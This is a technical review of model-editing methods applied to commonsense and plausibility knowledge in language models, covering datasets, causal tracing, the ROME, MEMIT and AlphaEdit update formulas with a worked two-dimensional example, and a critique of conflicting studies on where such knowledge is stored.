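# Editing Commonsense and Plausibility Knowledge in Language Models

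## What is commonsense knowledge, and how does it differ from facts about entities?

Commonsense knowledge is what people take for granted about everyday objects, events and other people, and mostly leave unsaid. Examples are that soil soaks up oil, that a butter knife is for spreading, and that someone who gets a compliment will probably smile. Language models learn a great deal of this from their training text, along with some mistakes. Model editing tries to correct a specific mistake with a targeted change to the trained model that leaves the rest of its behaviour alone. Researchers built most editing methods for facts about named entities, such as which city a landmark is in. Since around 2023, a smaller group has tried to edit everyday judgments, where it is less clear what the right answer is and where in the model the knowledge is stored.

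### Language models and model editing

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give a technical introduction to the kind that generates text, but the outline is short. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of blocks. (GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI that appears in much of the editing work, has 48 of them and about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or weights.) Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, a small neural network that works on one token at a time. Both layers add their result to what was already there, so that for the token at position $i$ the block at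 depth $l$ computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the contribution of the attention layer and $m$ that of the MLP layer. At the top of the stack the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token that could come next. To write text, it picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs again.

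Everything a language model gets right or wrong about the world depends on its weights, and training sets all of them together, so no one can simply look up the entry for butter knives and correct it. Retraining is expensive, and finetuning (further ordinary training) on a handful of corrections can disturb answers that were fine before. Researchers are therefore interested in more targeted changes. Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, describe the aim as adding new information, correcting inaccuracies or customising a model without the cost of retraining it. A good edit should still hold when the question is reworded, and it should not affect other subjects. For example, a model that has learned a new use for the butter knife should give the same answer as before about the chef's knife.

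### One right ending, or many

A prompt about an entity, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", has one right ending. To check an edit, it is enough to see whether the model's most probable next word is "Paris", or whatever city the edit was meant to install. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* that this check doesn't work for commonsense knowledge, where a prompt can have several right endings. "People eat" can be followed by rice, meat or bread. An apple can be green, red or yellow, but not transparent. If a model's most probable word after "People eat" is "rice", that is a good answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would also accept bread or reject gravel.

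They avoid this problem by giving the model a complete statement, such as "Soil absorbs oil", and taking whichever of the labels True and False gets the higher probability as its prediction. Most experiments on editing common sense use some version of this plausibility judgment. The format makes scoring easy, but a model asked for a recipe or a story writes text rather than labeling a finished sentence, and changing the label it gives a statement may not change what it writes.

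A second difference is that commonsense knowledge is mostly about kinds of things, so one statement often bears on others. If a person can breathe air, so can a dentist, whereas a fact about the Eiffel Tower implies almost nothing about other towers. Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, found that RoBERTa, an older transformer which they had trained to score plausibility, was inconsistent across related statements of this sort. It rated a chef knitting clothing as very plausible and a worker knitting a shirt as implausible. A simple inheritance rule would not fix this, because plausibility does not pass reliably up or down a hierarchy of kinds. For example, a baby can fit inside a shoebox but a person, in general, cannot, and a person can give birth but a man cannot. Anyone who corrects a commonsense statement therefore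 has to work out which other statements should change with it, a problem that hardly arises for facts about the Eiffel Tower.

### True, plausible, typical, probable

Four things that one might want a model to get right are easy to confuse. In *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018) distinguish two of them with the example of a man swallowing something, and the example can be extended to cover the other two.

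Suppose someone reports that a certain man swallowed a paintball last Saturday. Whether the report is *true* depends on what the man did, which general knowledge can't settle. The report is *plausible* either way, because a paintball, unlike a desk, is small enough to swallow. *Typical* is a narrower category than plausible, since men often swallow candy but hardly ever swallow paintballs. Wang and colleagues argued that earlier work on which nouns go with which verbs had captured what is typical but missed what is merely plausible.

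The fourth notion applies to strings of words rather than the events they describe. A string is *probable* to the degree that a model predicts those words in that order, and this can differ greatly from the other three notions. "He swallowed his pride" is a much more familiar string than "he swallowed a paintball", though it does not describe literal swallowing. Conversely, a man swallows his own saliva all day, but almost nobody writes about it. This gap is called reporting bias, and it arises because people do not bother to state the obvious. Porada and colleagues note that texts are more likely to mention a person dying than a person breathing. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that writers rarely mention that penguins are black, while the stock phrase "black sheep" links the colour to an animal that is mostly not black.

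Of the four, plausibility is the one that editing work usually claims to be about. It comes in degrees, so a True/False label has to set a cutoff somewhere on the scale. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how well a complete described situation accords with knowledge of events and of the ordinary world. It builds graded sets by changing one word. For example, if someone catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, a goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. Reasonable people will disagree about the middle two, and the human raters disagreed most near the boundary between them.

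Language models still struggle to judge what is typical. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,354 sets of everyday events, each with a typical and an atypical sequel. For example, if someone thanks their boss, the typical sequel is that they mean it, and the atypical one is that they are in tears. Participants in the United States and ten models from five families rated how likely each sequel was. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored above 0.4 for both kinds of sequel, with 0.43 for the typical ones and 0.51 for the atypical.

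### What string probabilities do and do not separate

Since a language model is built to assign probabilities to strings, a natural hope is to read its common sense straight off them. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. Researchers usually add up logarithms instead, which for a sentence of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives

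$$\log P(abc) = \log P(a) + \log P(b \mid a) + \log P(c \mid ab).$$

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses descriptions of events in matched sets of four. One set describes baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) and a sigh (inconceivable). Baking a cake in a freezer would break a law of nature, but we can at least imagine a world with different laws. Baking one inside a sigh makes no sense under any laws of nature, because a sigh is not the kind of thing that can have a cake inside it.

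When 149 participants sorted the descriptions, they told all four kinds apart, including the impossible and the inconceivable. But when people rated how likely the events were, the impossible ones averaged 5.0 out of 100 and the inconceivable ones 4.2. So people do not seem to use likelihood to distinguish these two kinds.

The string probabilities of neural language models separated all four kinds. A baseline that only counts short runs of words did not, which suggests that the models had learned more than which words sit next to each other. Hu and colleagues are cautious about this result because text is a skewed sample of the world, both from reporting bias and because fiction is full of impossible events. Fiction may partly explain the result, since many stories have people doing things that physics forbids, but very few describe events like baking inside a sigh.

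Language models can fail to tell possible events from impossible ones when typicality and word associations are misleading. These cues had helped models in earlier tests, so Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, designed a test in which they mislead. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" can end with "doctor", which is typical; "guest", which is possible but odd and unrelated to diseases; or "medication", which is related to diseases but impossible, since medication can't discover anything. A model passes if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Models did well with "doctor" against an unrelated impossible word such as "stamp", but with "guest" against "medication", every model tested performed at or below chance, in both English and Mandarin. Larger models did no better. Across the ten Pythia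 models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and have copies saved throughout training, accuracy on this comparison never rose above chance, and the larger models if anything got worse as training went on.

The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues varied one phrase in an otherwise neutral sentence, while Michaelov and colleagues chose words to favor the wrong answer. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies Michaelov and colleagues' impossible English sentences as "inconceivable", because the subject is the wrong kind of thing for the verb. The failure is therefore worse than it first looks, since the models preferred sentences from the least plausible of the four categories to merely improbable ones. Lepori and colleagues also find that models' internal states separate the categories better than string probabilities do. Michaelov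 and colleagues tested only 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs, with one type of impossibility, on open models from 2025 or earlier that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Another test uses Turkish sentences in which a relative clause can describe either of two nouns. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), native speakers chose one reading 38.9 percentage points more often when world knowledge favoured it. The log-probabilities of three language models shifted much less, and in one model they shifted in the opposite direction.

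An edit can make a sentence more probable without making the model treat it as plausible. There is also no obvious probability cut-off between plausible and implausible sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that probabilities are informative about grammar within closely matched pairs but separate unmatched good and bad sentences poorly. Plausibility very likely has the same problem, because length and rare words greatly lower a sentence's probability.

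### Where the statements come from

Most of the editing experiments draw on three older collections. One is PEP3k, a dataset that Wang and colleagues made in 2018, which includes items such as "man swallow paintball" (plausible). Crowdworkers wrote subject-verb and verb-object pairs using 150 concrete verbs and 450 concrete nouns, with instructions to include odd pairs and ignore metaphor. The researchers randomly combined these pairs into subject-verb-object triples and had five workers vote on each. They kept 3,062 triples, half plausible and half implausible, and all five voters agreed on 90% of them. A classifier using only word vectors, which represent words by the contexts they appear in, reached 68% accuracy on these triples. Adding human ratings of size, weight and similar properties raised accuracy to 76%.

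The second collection, 20 Questions or 20Q, comes from a guessing game in which one player has a topic in mind and the other asks questions like "Does it lay eggs?" Annotators answered these questions on a scale from "always" to "never". Porada and colleagues turned the simple questions into 5,096 triples, again split evenly between plausible and implausible. They labeled a triple implausible if the answer was "never" and plausible otherwise, so "cat hatch egg" is implausible, but something that happens only rarely is plausible. The two datasets therefore use the same labels for slightly different properties, physical possibility in PEP3k and whether something ever happens in 20Q.

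*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of some 877,000 if-then statements about events and the people in them. It covers nine relations, such as what a person intended, what they needed to do first, and how others react. For "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the entries include that PersonY will smile, that PersonY will feel flattered and that PersonX wanted to be nice. Up to three workers each gave as many as four answers for a relation, and the collection keeps the different answers because several can be right at once. A later version, which Reddy and Kuo use, has 1.33 million entries and 23 relations, including what objects are for and where people keep them.

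### Why edit common sense at all

The simplest reason to edit a model's commonsense knowledge is to correct its wrong judgments. Gupta and colleagues want to do this as errors turn up, without retraining. Models still make such errors, and in Baghel and colleagues' study the best model judge classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly.

Reddy and Kuo give another reason for editing commonsense knowledge, which is that it is partly local. In one household the butter knife doubles as a screwdriver. In a lactose-free home "milk" means oat or almond milk, so an assistant that assumes dairy milk is wrong there but would be right in other homes. The edit in these cases replaces a typical answer with one that fits the household, rather than correcting a general error.

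Researchers also implant beliefs to study them. In synthetic document finetuning, they choose a claim, often a false one so that the model cannot already know it, and train the model on documents that take the claim for granted. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a language model wrote documents such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained 25 models on one fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), this training changed a Llama model's beliefs even though the model rated the documents in many domains as highly synthetic.

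## How does a direct edit to a model's weights work?

Most attempts to edit common sense build on a family of methods called locate-then-edit. These methods first find the layers that matter most for a prediction, then calculate a change to the weights in those layers. Two early examples, both from 2022, are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one layer, and MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts into several layers. Later methods reuse most of their mathematics.

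### Finding the layers with causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way to find which hidden states carry the information behind a particular answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right next word is "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model gets the unaltered prompt, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. This obscures which building the prompt is about, so the model will probably get the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried much of the information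 the model needed to produce the answer.

Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the three runs. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o].$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability, and the indirect effect is how much of that lost probability returns when one state is restored. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so the total effect was 0.922.

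Averaging the indirect effect over many prompts gives the average indirect effect, or AIE. Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues measured an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. States right before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

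A hidden state contains contributions from both attention and MLP layers, so the researchers also restored each kind separately. At the subject's last token, MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention contributions only 1.6. They then restored a hidden state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values so that the MLPs could not use the restored state. Restoring the lowest layers now did very little, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. This pattern did not appear when they froze attention instead. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

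All of these prompts were about entities. Gupta and colleagues later also traced everyday statements, corrupting the verb and object as well as the subject.

### An MLP layer as a memory

The next step relies on a particular view of what an MLP layer does. The layer multiplies its input $x$ by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W$:

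$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(x)), \qquad m = Wk.$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the input, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $m$ is what the layer adds to the hidden state. ROME and MEMIT treat $k$ as a key and $m$ as the value stored under it. At the last token of "The Space Needle", the key stands for the building and the value for the information stored about it. To change a fact, the editor changes $W$ so that the same key produces a different value.

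Because $W$ is a matrix, keys that point in similar directions must share part of their output. Changing the value for one key therefore also changes the value for every other key that overlaps with the change, which would not happen in a database.

To get the key, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after about 50 short random pieces of text and averages the results. The new value is harder to find, since nobody knows in advance which list of numbers means "is in Paris". Both methods search for it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. In MEMIT the search is for a vector $\delta$ to add to the subject's hidden state $h$ at the last of the layers it will edit:

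$$\delta = \underset{\delta}{\text{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h+\delta}\left[\,o \mid x_j + p\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $o$ the desired answer, $x_j$ one of $N$ random prefixes, and the subscript means that the model runs with $\delta$ added. In words, the search looks for the addition that makes the desired answer most likely across different contexts. ROME's version also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the building does not turn into something else when it moves. No weights have changed at this stage.

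### The update formula

What remains is to change $W$ so that the layer produces the new value by itself. Call the wanted change in its output $R$, which is the new value minus the current one, and call the change to the weights $\Delta$. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive $\Delta$ for MEMIT from a least-squares problem. For a single edit, it comes down to minimising

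$$\|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|\Delta k - R\|^2.$$

$K_0$ is a matrix whose columns are the keys already in use. The first term is the disturbance to existing knowledge, and the second is how far the edit falls short. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta\,(K_0K_0^T + kk^T) = Rk^T$, and therefore

$$\Delta = R\,k^T\,(C_0 + k k^T)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^T.$$

The superscript $T$ turns a column into a row, and $-1$ marks a matrix inverse. For a batch of edits, $k$ and $R$ become matrices with one column per edit. $C_0$ measures how heavily existing keys use each direction. Nobody can list all the keys a model learned in training, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ as $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$, the average of $kk^T$ over keys from sample text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that is typically 15,000. Raising $\lambda$ protects old knowledge more but makes new knowledge harder to write.

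ROME's formula differs slightly because it requires $\Delta k = R$ exactly and minimises the disturbance under that constraint. This works well for one fact, but the disturbances add up as more facts are edited.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of the desired change. Because a change in one layer alters the keys in all later ones, it then runs the model again before editing layer 4 to produce a fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way up to layer 8, where the edit has to produce the whole remainder.

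After 10,000 edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME, which had begun to degrade at 32 edits. But MEMIT also changed some answers about similar subjects that should have stayed the same, and the score on those subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see what the formula does. Let the key to edit be $k = (1, 0)$, and let existing keys use both directions equally, so that $C_0$ is the identity matrix. Then $C_0 + kk^T$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, its inverse has ½ and 1, and

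$$\Delta = R\,(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 0).$$

Applied to $k$ itself, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}R$, only half of the wanted change. A neighbouring key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, stands for something the edit should not change, but its output still moves by $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2}R = 0.4R$.

The result for the edited key depends heavily on how much existing knowledge uses the first direction:

| $C_0$ | Use of the first direction | Change at the edited key | Change at the neighbour |
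|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.1, 1) | rare | 0.91R | 0.73R |
| identity | moderate | 0.50R | 0.40R |
| diag(10, 1) | heavy | 0.09R | 0.07R |

When a direction is heavily used, the edit makes little of the intended change. An editor can reach the full change $R$ by asking for a larger one or lowering $\lambda$, but the neighbour always moves 80% as far as the edited key, so it then moves by $0.8R$. Many existing keys have a component in a heavily used direction, so forcing the edit disturbs many neighbours. When the direction is rarely used, the neighbour also moves a long way, but there are few such neighbours.

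Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the general form of this ratio. After an exact edit to the key $k$, the output for another key $q$ moves by $R$ times

$$\frac{q^T C_0^{-1} k}{k^T C_0^{-1} k}.$$

An edit can leave everything else untouched only if the edited key has zero overlap with every other key. Every layer of every model examined had some overlap, although it was close to zero for most pairs of keys and larger models had less.

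The ratio also shows when $C_0$ can help. Suppose the first direction is heavily used, with $C_0 = \text{diag}(10, 1)$, and the key to edit is now $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has a component in the less-used second direction. The formula writes most of the change in that direction, so an exact edit moves the output for the key $(1, 0)$ by only $0.19R$, compared with $0.8R$ if $C_0$ were the identity. A key can therefore be edited fairly cleanly only if it has a distinctive component.

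### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit takes this idea further and allows changes only in directions that existing knowledge barely uses. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute $K_0K_0^T$. They keep only its eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, which are the directions in which these keys have almost no component. From these they build a projection matrix $P$, which removes everything else from the update. The formula for a batch of edits becomes

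$$\Delta = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}.$$

$K_1$ holds the keys of the new edits, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve. $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula no longer includes $C_0$ because $P$ now provides the protection that $C_0$ did.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that all existing keys lie along the first direction. $P$ then removes the first component of any update and keeps the second. A first edit to $(0.8, 0.6)$ achieves about 26% of $R$ and leaves the output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged. But an edit to $(1, 0)$ has no effect, because that key lies entirely along the direction that $P$ removes.

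Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, an 8-billion-parameter model, in batches. The model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also scored higher on neighbouring subjects, with 67.9% against MEMIT's 51.6%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%. AlphaEdit's changes therefore still affected neighbouring subjects considerably, despite its mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because eigenvalues below 0.01 are not exactly zero.

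In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, the share of successful edits had dropped to 48 or 49% on all four models they tested, about chance level. GPT-J recovered to 98% at 10,000, which they could not explain. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two newer models that arrange their layers differently. Even where the scores were good, the edited models wrote incoherent text, though Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a bug in the published code.

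### How researchers judge editors in 2026

The scores above mostly compare the probability of the new answer with that of the old one. Another common test uses teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once, so that it predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that would have started with the wrong first name still gets credit for the surname if it predicts "Coppola" after being given "Horacio".

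*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested edits to Llama-2-7b-chat on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers made one edit at a time, let the model answer freely, and had another language model mark the answers. The success rate averaged 38.5% across six editing methods, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Besides teacher forcing, the main cause of the gap was that earlier tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after it. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in sequence, success fell to around 10%.

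Newer work largely evaluates edits with free decoding, in which the model continues from its own output. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes it a core metric. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure whether an edit produces the intended answer (reliability), still works when the question is reworded (generalization), leaves unrelated answers unchanged (locality) and carries over to questions that depend on it (portability). On a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, AlphaEdit scored 46 out of 100 for reliability and 7.6 for portability after a sequence of edits. Locality fell to 8, from an already low 15.5 in the unedited model. ROME scored 1 for reliability and zero on the other three measures.

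A method called SCR beat every weight edit it was tested against. It leaves the weights unchanged, stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. On the same model it scored 90 for reliability and 45 for portability, with no loss of locality, but each answer takes longer. These results are a strong argument against editing weights when the goal is only to have a model use a new fact.

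### One subject, one short answer, one place

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a piece of knowledge has a single subject, whose last token supplies the key. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that when the last token of the question was used instead, MEMIT's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 37.6%, and from 64.3% to 27.1% on reworded questions. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) shows that several edits to one subject in the same batch conflict, because the formula then has to produce different values from the same key.

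Everyday statements fit this assumption poorly. Gupta and colleagues point out that a plausibility judgment depends on the subject, the verb and the object together. A tree kicking a ball is implausible, for example, even though trees, kicking and balls are all ordinary. These models also process text from left to right, so the key at "soil" is identical in "Soil absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs fire". An edit at that token has to store something that later layers will apply to oil but not to fire.

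Editing at the verb or the object avoids this, but may have the same problem as the worked example. Words like "kick" and "ball" occur in a great many sentences, so their keys should lie mostly in heavily used directions, where edits are harder to make and affect other sentences more. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result, and it could be too pessimistic. By the time the model reaches "ball", attention has mixed in information about the tree, which may give the key the distinctive component it needs.

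The second assumption is that there is one short answer to aim for. The search for $\delta$ raises the probability of a single chosen answer, which lowers the probability of others. This is the desired effect when moving the Space Needle to Paris, but making "rice" more likely after "People eat" lowers the probability of "bread", which is also correct. Using True and False as the answers avoids this problem, but then any $\delta$ that makes the model answer True to "Soil absorbs oil" can satisfy the search, even one that makes it answer True to almost anything about soil.

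The last assumption is that the knowledge sits in one place, which is doubtful even for facts about entities. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. When they used ROME to edit each fact at different layers, the edits did not work better where tracing had found the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit. A successful edit to a plausibility judgment is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores its common sense, and a clear tracing result does not guarantee that an edit at that location will work.

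## Is common sense stored more diffusely across layers than facts are?

Two groups have traced everyday statements through language models and reached opposite conclusions. Gupta and colleagues found that plausibility judgments depend mostly on a few early MLP layers. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, concluded that commonsense knowledge is dispersed over MLP and attention layers, and that editing a few fixed layers is therefore unreasonable. The experiments differed in too many ways to settle the question. Neither group traced a sizeable set of facts under the same conditions as its everyday statements, which would be necessary to compare how diffusely facts and common sense are stored.

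### Early peaks for True/False judgments

Gupta and colleagues had GPT-2 XL and the smaller GPT-2 Large label short statements True or False. Without further training, GPT-2 XL correctly labeled 51.30% of the PEP3k statements and 51.87% of the 20Q statements, about what guessing would give. Causal tracing on this model showed no pattern.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection of labeled statements, 1,225 from PEP3k and 2,006 from 20Q. Accuracy rose to 77.12% on PEP3k and 73.96% on 20Q. When they repeated the tracing, the average indirect effect (AIE) was much higher and had clear peaks.

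They had suspected this link between accuracy and tracing. If a model's answers are at chance level, adding noise to the prompt can hardly make them worse, so restoring a clean hidden state has little lost accuracy to recover. The lack of a pattern in the untuned model is therefore not evidence that its common sense is diffuse. The model may encode the fact that soil absorbs oil but be unable to express it as a label, or it may not encode the fact at all.

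In the fine-tuned models, the researchers traced only statements that the model had labeled correctly, and corrupted the subject, the verb and the object in separate runs. One region with a high AIE was the end of the prompt in the late layers, where the model is about to answer. The other was at the corrupted word itself, in much earlier layers. On PEP3k, the AIE at the last token of that word was highest in these layers:

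| Corrupted word | GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Object | 12 | 12 |

Freezing the MLP outputs at their corrupted values made a clear difference in the early layers, as it had for facts. Gupta and colleagues concluded that common sense depends on earlier MLP layers than facts do. Meng and colleagues found that the peak for facts in GPT-2 XL was at layer 15. The subject and verb peaks for common sense are well below that, but the object peak is only three layers lower.

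Meng and colleagues, though, traced the original GPT-2 XL as it completed sentences about entities, while Gupta and colleagues traced a version trained for 20 passes over the same 1,225 statements to answer True or False. This training may have produced the early peaks by teaching the model a new way to get from the words to the label. Later changes to the weights can change the pattern, since the AIE at the verb rose after the researchers edited there. A good control would have been to trace facts in the fine-tuned model, using statements such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and the same two labels.

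### Dispersed storage for written answers

To trace free-text answers, Huang and colleagues took prompts from ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events. In one example, PersonX is about to get married and, as a result, wants to "live happily ever after". Their method, Knowledge Localization for Free-Text (KLFT), keeps the clean, corrupted and restored runs of causal tracing but changes what the noise covers and how recovery is scored.

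The noise covers everything before the phrase that names the relation, so in this example it covers the whole event rather than one word. For the score, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 (8B) each rate how similar the text from the restored run is to the target answer. The contribution of layer $l$ is the average of the two ratings:

$$P_l = \frac{S_1^l + S_2^l}{2}.$$

The researchers first compared a single fact, that Apple owns Beats Music, with an everyday item about telling someone that they are being insolent. The everyday item showed high scores in both MLP and attention layers. They then replaced "PersonX" with various names and kept only the locations that came up every time, to remove anything specific to one name. They also traced 100 items for each of 23 relations, 2,300 in total, and recorded the three highest-scoring layers for each item. The highest-scoring MLP layers were mostly in the front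 and middle of the model, with some elsewhere, while the highest-scoring attention layers were scattered over most of the model's depth.

The two groups disagree less about MLP layers than their conclusions suggest. Gupta and colleagues also found their peaks in the front and middle of the model, where earlier work had placed facts. The two groups disagree mainly about attention.

KLFT could also make knowledge look scattered when it is not. It assigns three layers to every item, even when all layers score about the same. Small fluctuations in the ratings would then decide which three it picks, and the total over many items would look dispersed. The ratings can also be low when the restored model has recovered the relevant information. If it writes that PersonX wants to go on a honeymoon, it has clearly recovered the information about the wedding, but its answer is not very similar to the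 expected answer, "live happily ever after".

The new scoring wasn't strictly necessary. Huang and colleagues say that the probability of a long answer cannot be obtained directly, but it can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The original measure of recovery would therefore have worked, and it would have made the results much easier to compare with those for facts.

A more serious problem is that the model may not have produced the target answers even in the clean run. Huang and colleagues do not report excluding items that the model got wrong in that run, and the unedited GPT-J scored only 14.5 out of 100 on their benchmark for producing the target. If the clean run does not produce "live happily ever after", restoring its hidden states will not produce it either. The result would then probably resemble the patternless one that Gupta and colleagues got from a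 model that was guessing.

It is also unclear which tokens the researchers restored. An earlier, anonymous version of the paper specifies only the last token of the corrupted text, while the later version mentions "some tokens". When noise corrupts a whole event, this choice could matter a lot, because restoring one token leaves the rest corrupted.

### The recall experiment

Huang and colleagues checked their result with a second experiment that involves no noise. They ran the model on 1,150 facts and 1,150 everyday items and compared the hidden state going into each layer with the one coming out. One comparison was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the other, they converted both states into predictions of the next token, took the 50 most probable tokens from each, and measured the overlap between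 the two sets $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}.$$

If the two sets have 40 tokens in common, for example, the overlap is 0.8. The researchers describe the results as follows:

| Layers | Similarity for facts | Similarity for everyday items |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Well above zero in the middle, near zero elsewhere | Near zero only in the front and middle |
| Attention | Near zero in most layers | Near zero in most layers |

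They interpret these numbers in two opposite ways. When they introduce the experiment, they assume that layers with a similarity near zero have the greatest impact, since these layers change the hidden state most. When they discuss the results, they say that a similarity near zero means the layer is not very helpful for the final prediction.

If a value near zero means a large contribution, everyday items depend on the front and middle MLP layers and on most attention layers, as Huang and colleagues conclude. But facts would then depend on MLP layers outside the middle, contrary to the earlier tracing results, and also on most attention layers.

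If near zero instead means a small contribution, facts depend on the middle MLP layers, as expected, but everyday items depend on the later ones, and attention contributes little to either. So neither interpretation supports the paper's contrast between facts and common sense. The anonymous version lacks the sentence about layers being unhelpful, which removes the contradiction but leaves the odd result for facts.

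The measure has other weaknesses. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a layer's output can be at right angles to its input and still be too small to affect the answer. And since nothing in the prompt is corrupted, the measure can't distinguish a layer that supplies knowledge about weddings from one that works out the grammar of the next word.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless use cosine similarity to choose which layers to edit in their method, DEM. When they left the attention layers unedited, DEM's efficacy score fell by only 1.8 points from 60.3. The drop might have been larger if attention layers held much of the knowledge, although the success of an edit is a poor guide to where knowledge is stored.

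### Why the two studies might disagree

The table lists the main differences between the two tracing experiments.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | True or False | Phrase or sentence |
| Model | GPT-2 Large and XL | Not named for the tracing |
| Training on the task | Fine-tuned | None reported |
| Corrupted text | Subject, verb or object | Whole event |
| Measure of recovery | Probability of the right label | Similarity to one target answer |
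| Summary | Average over items | Top three layers of each item |

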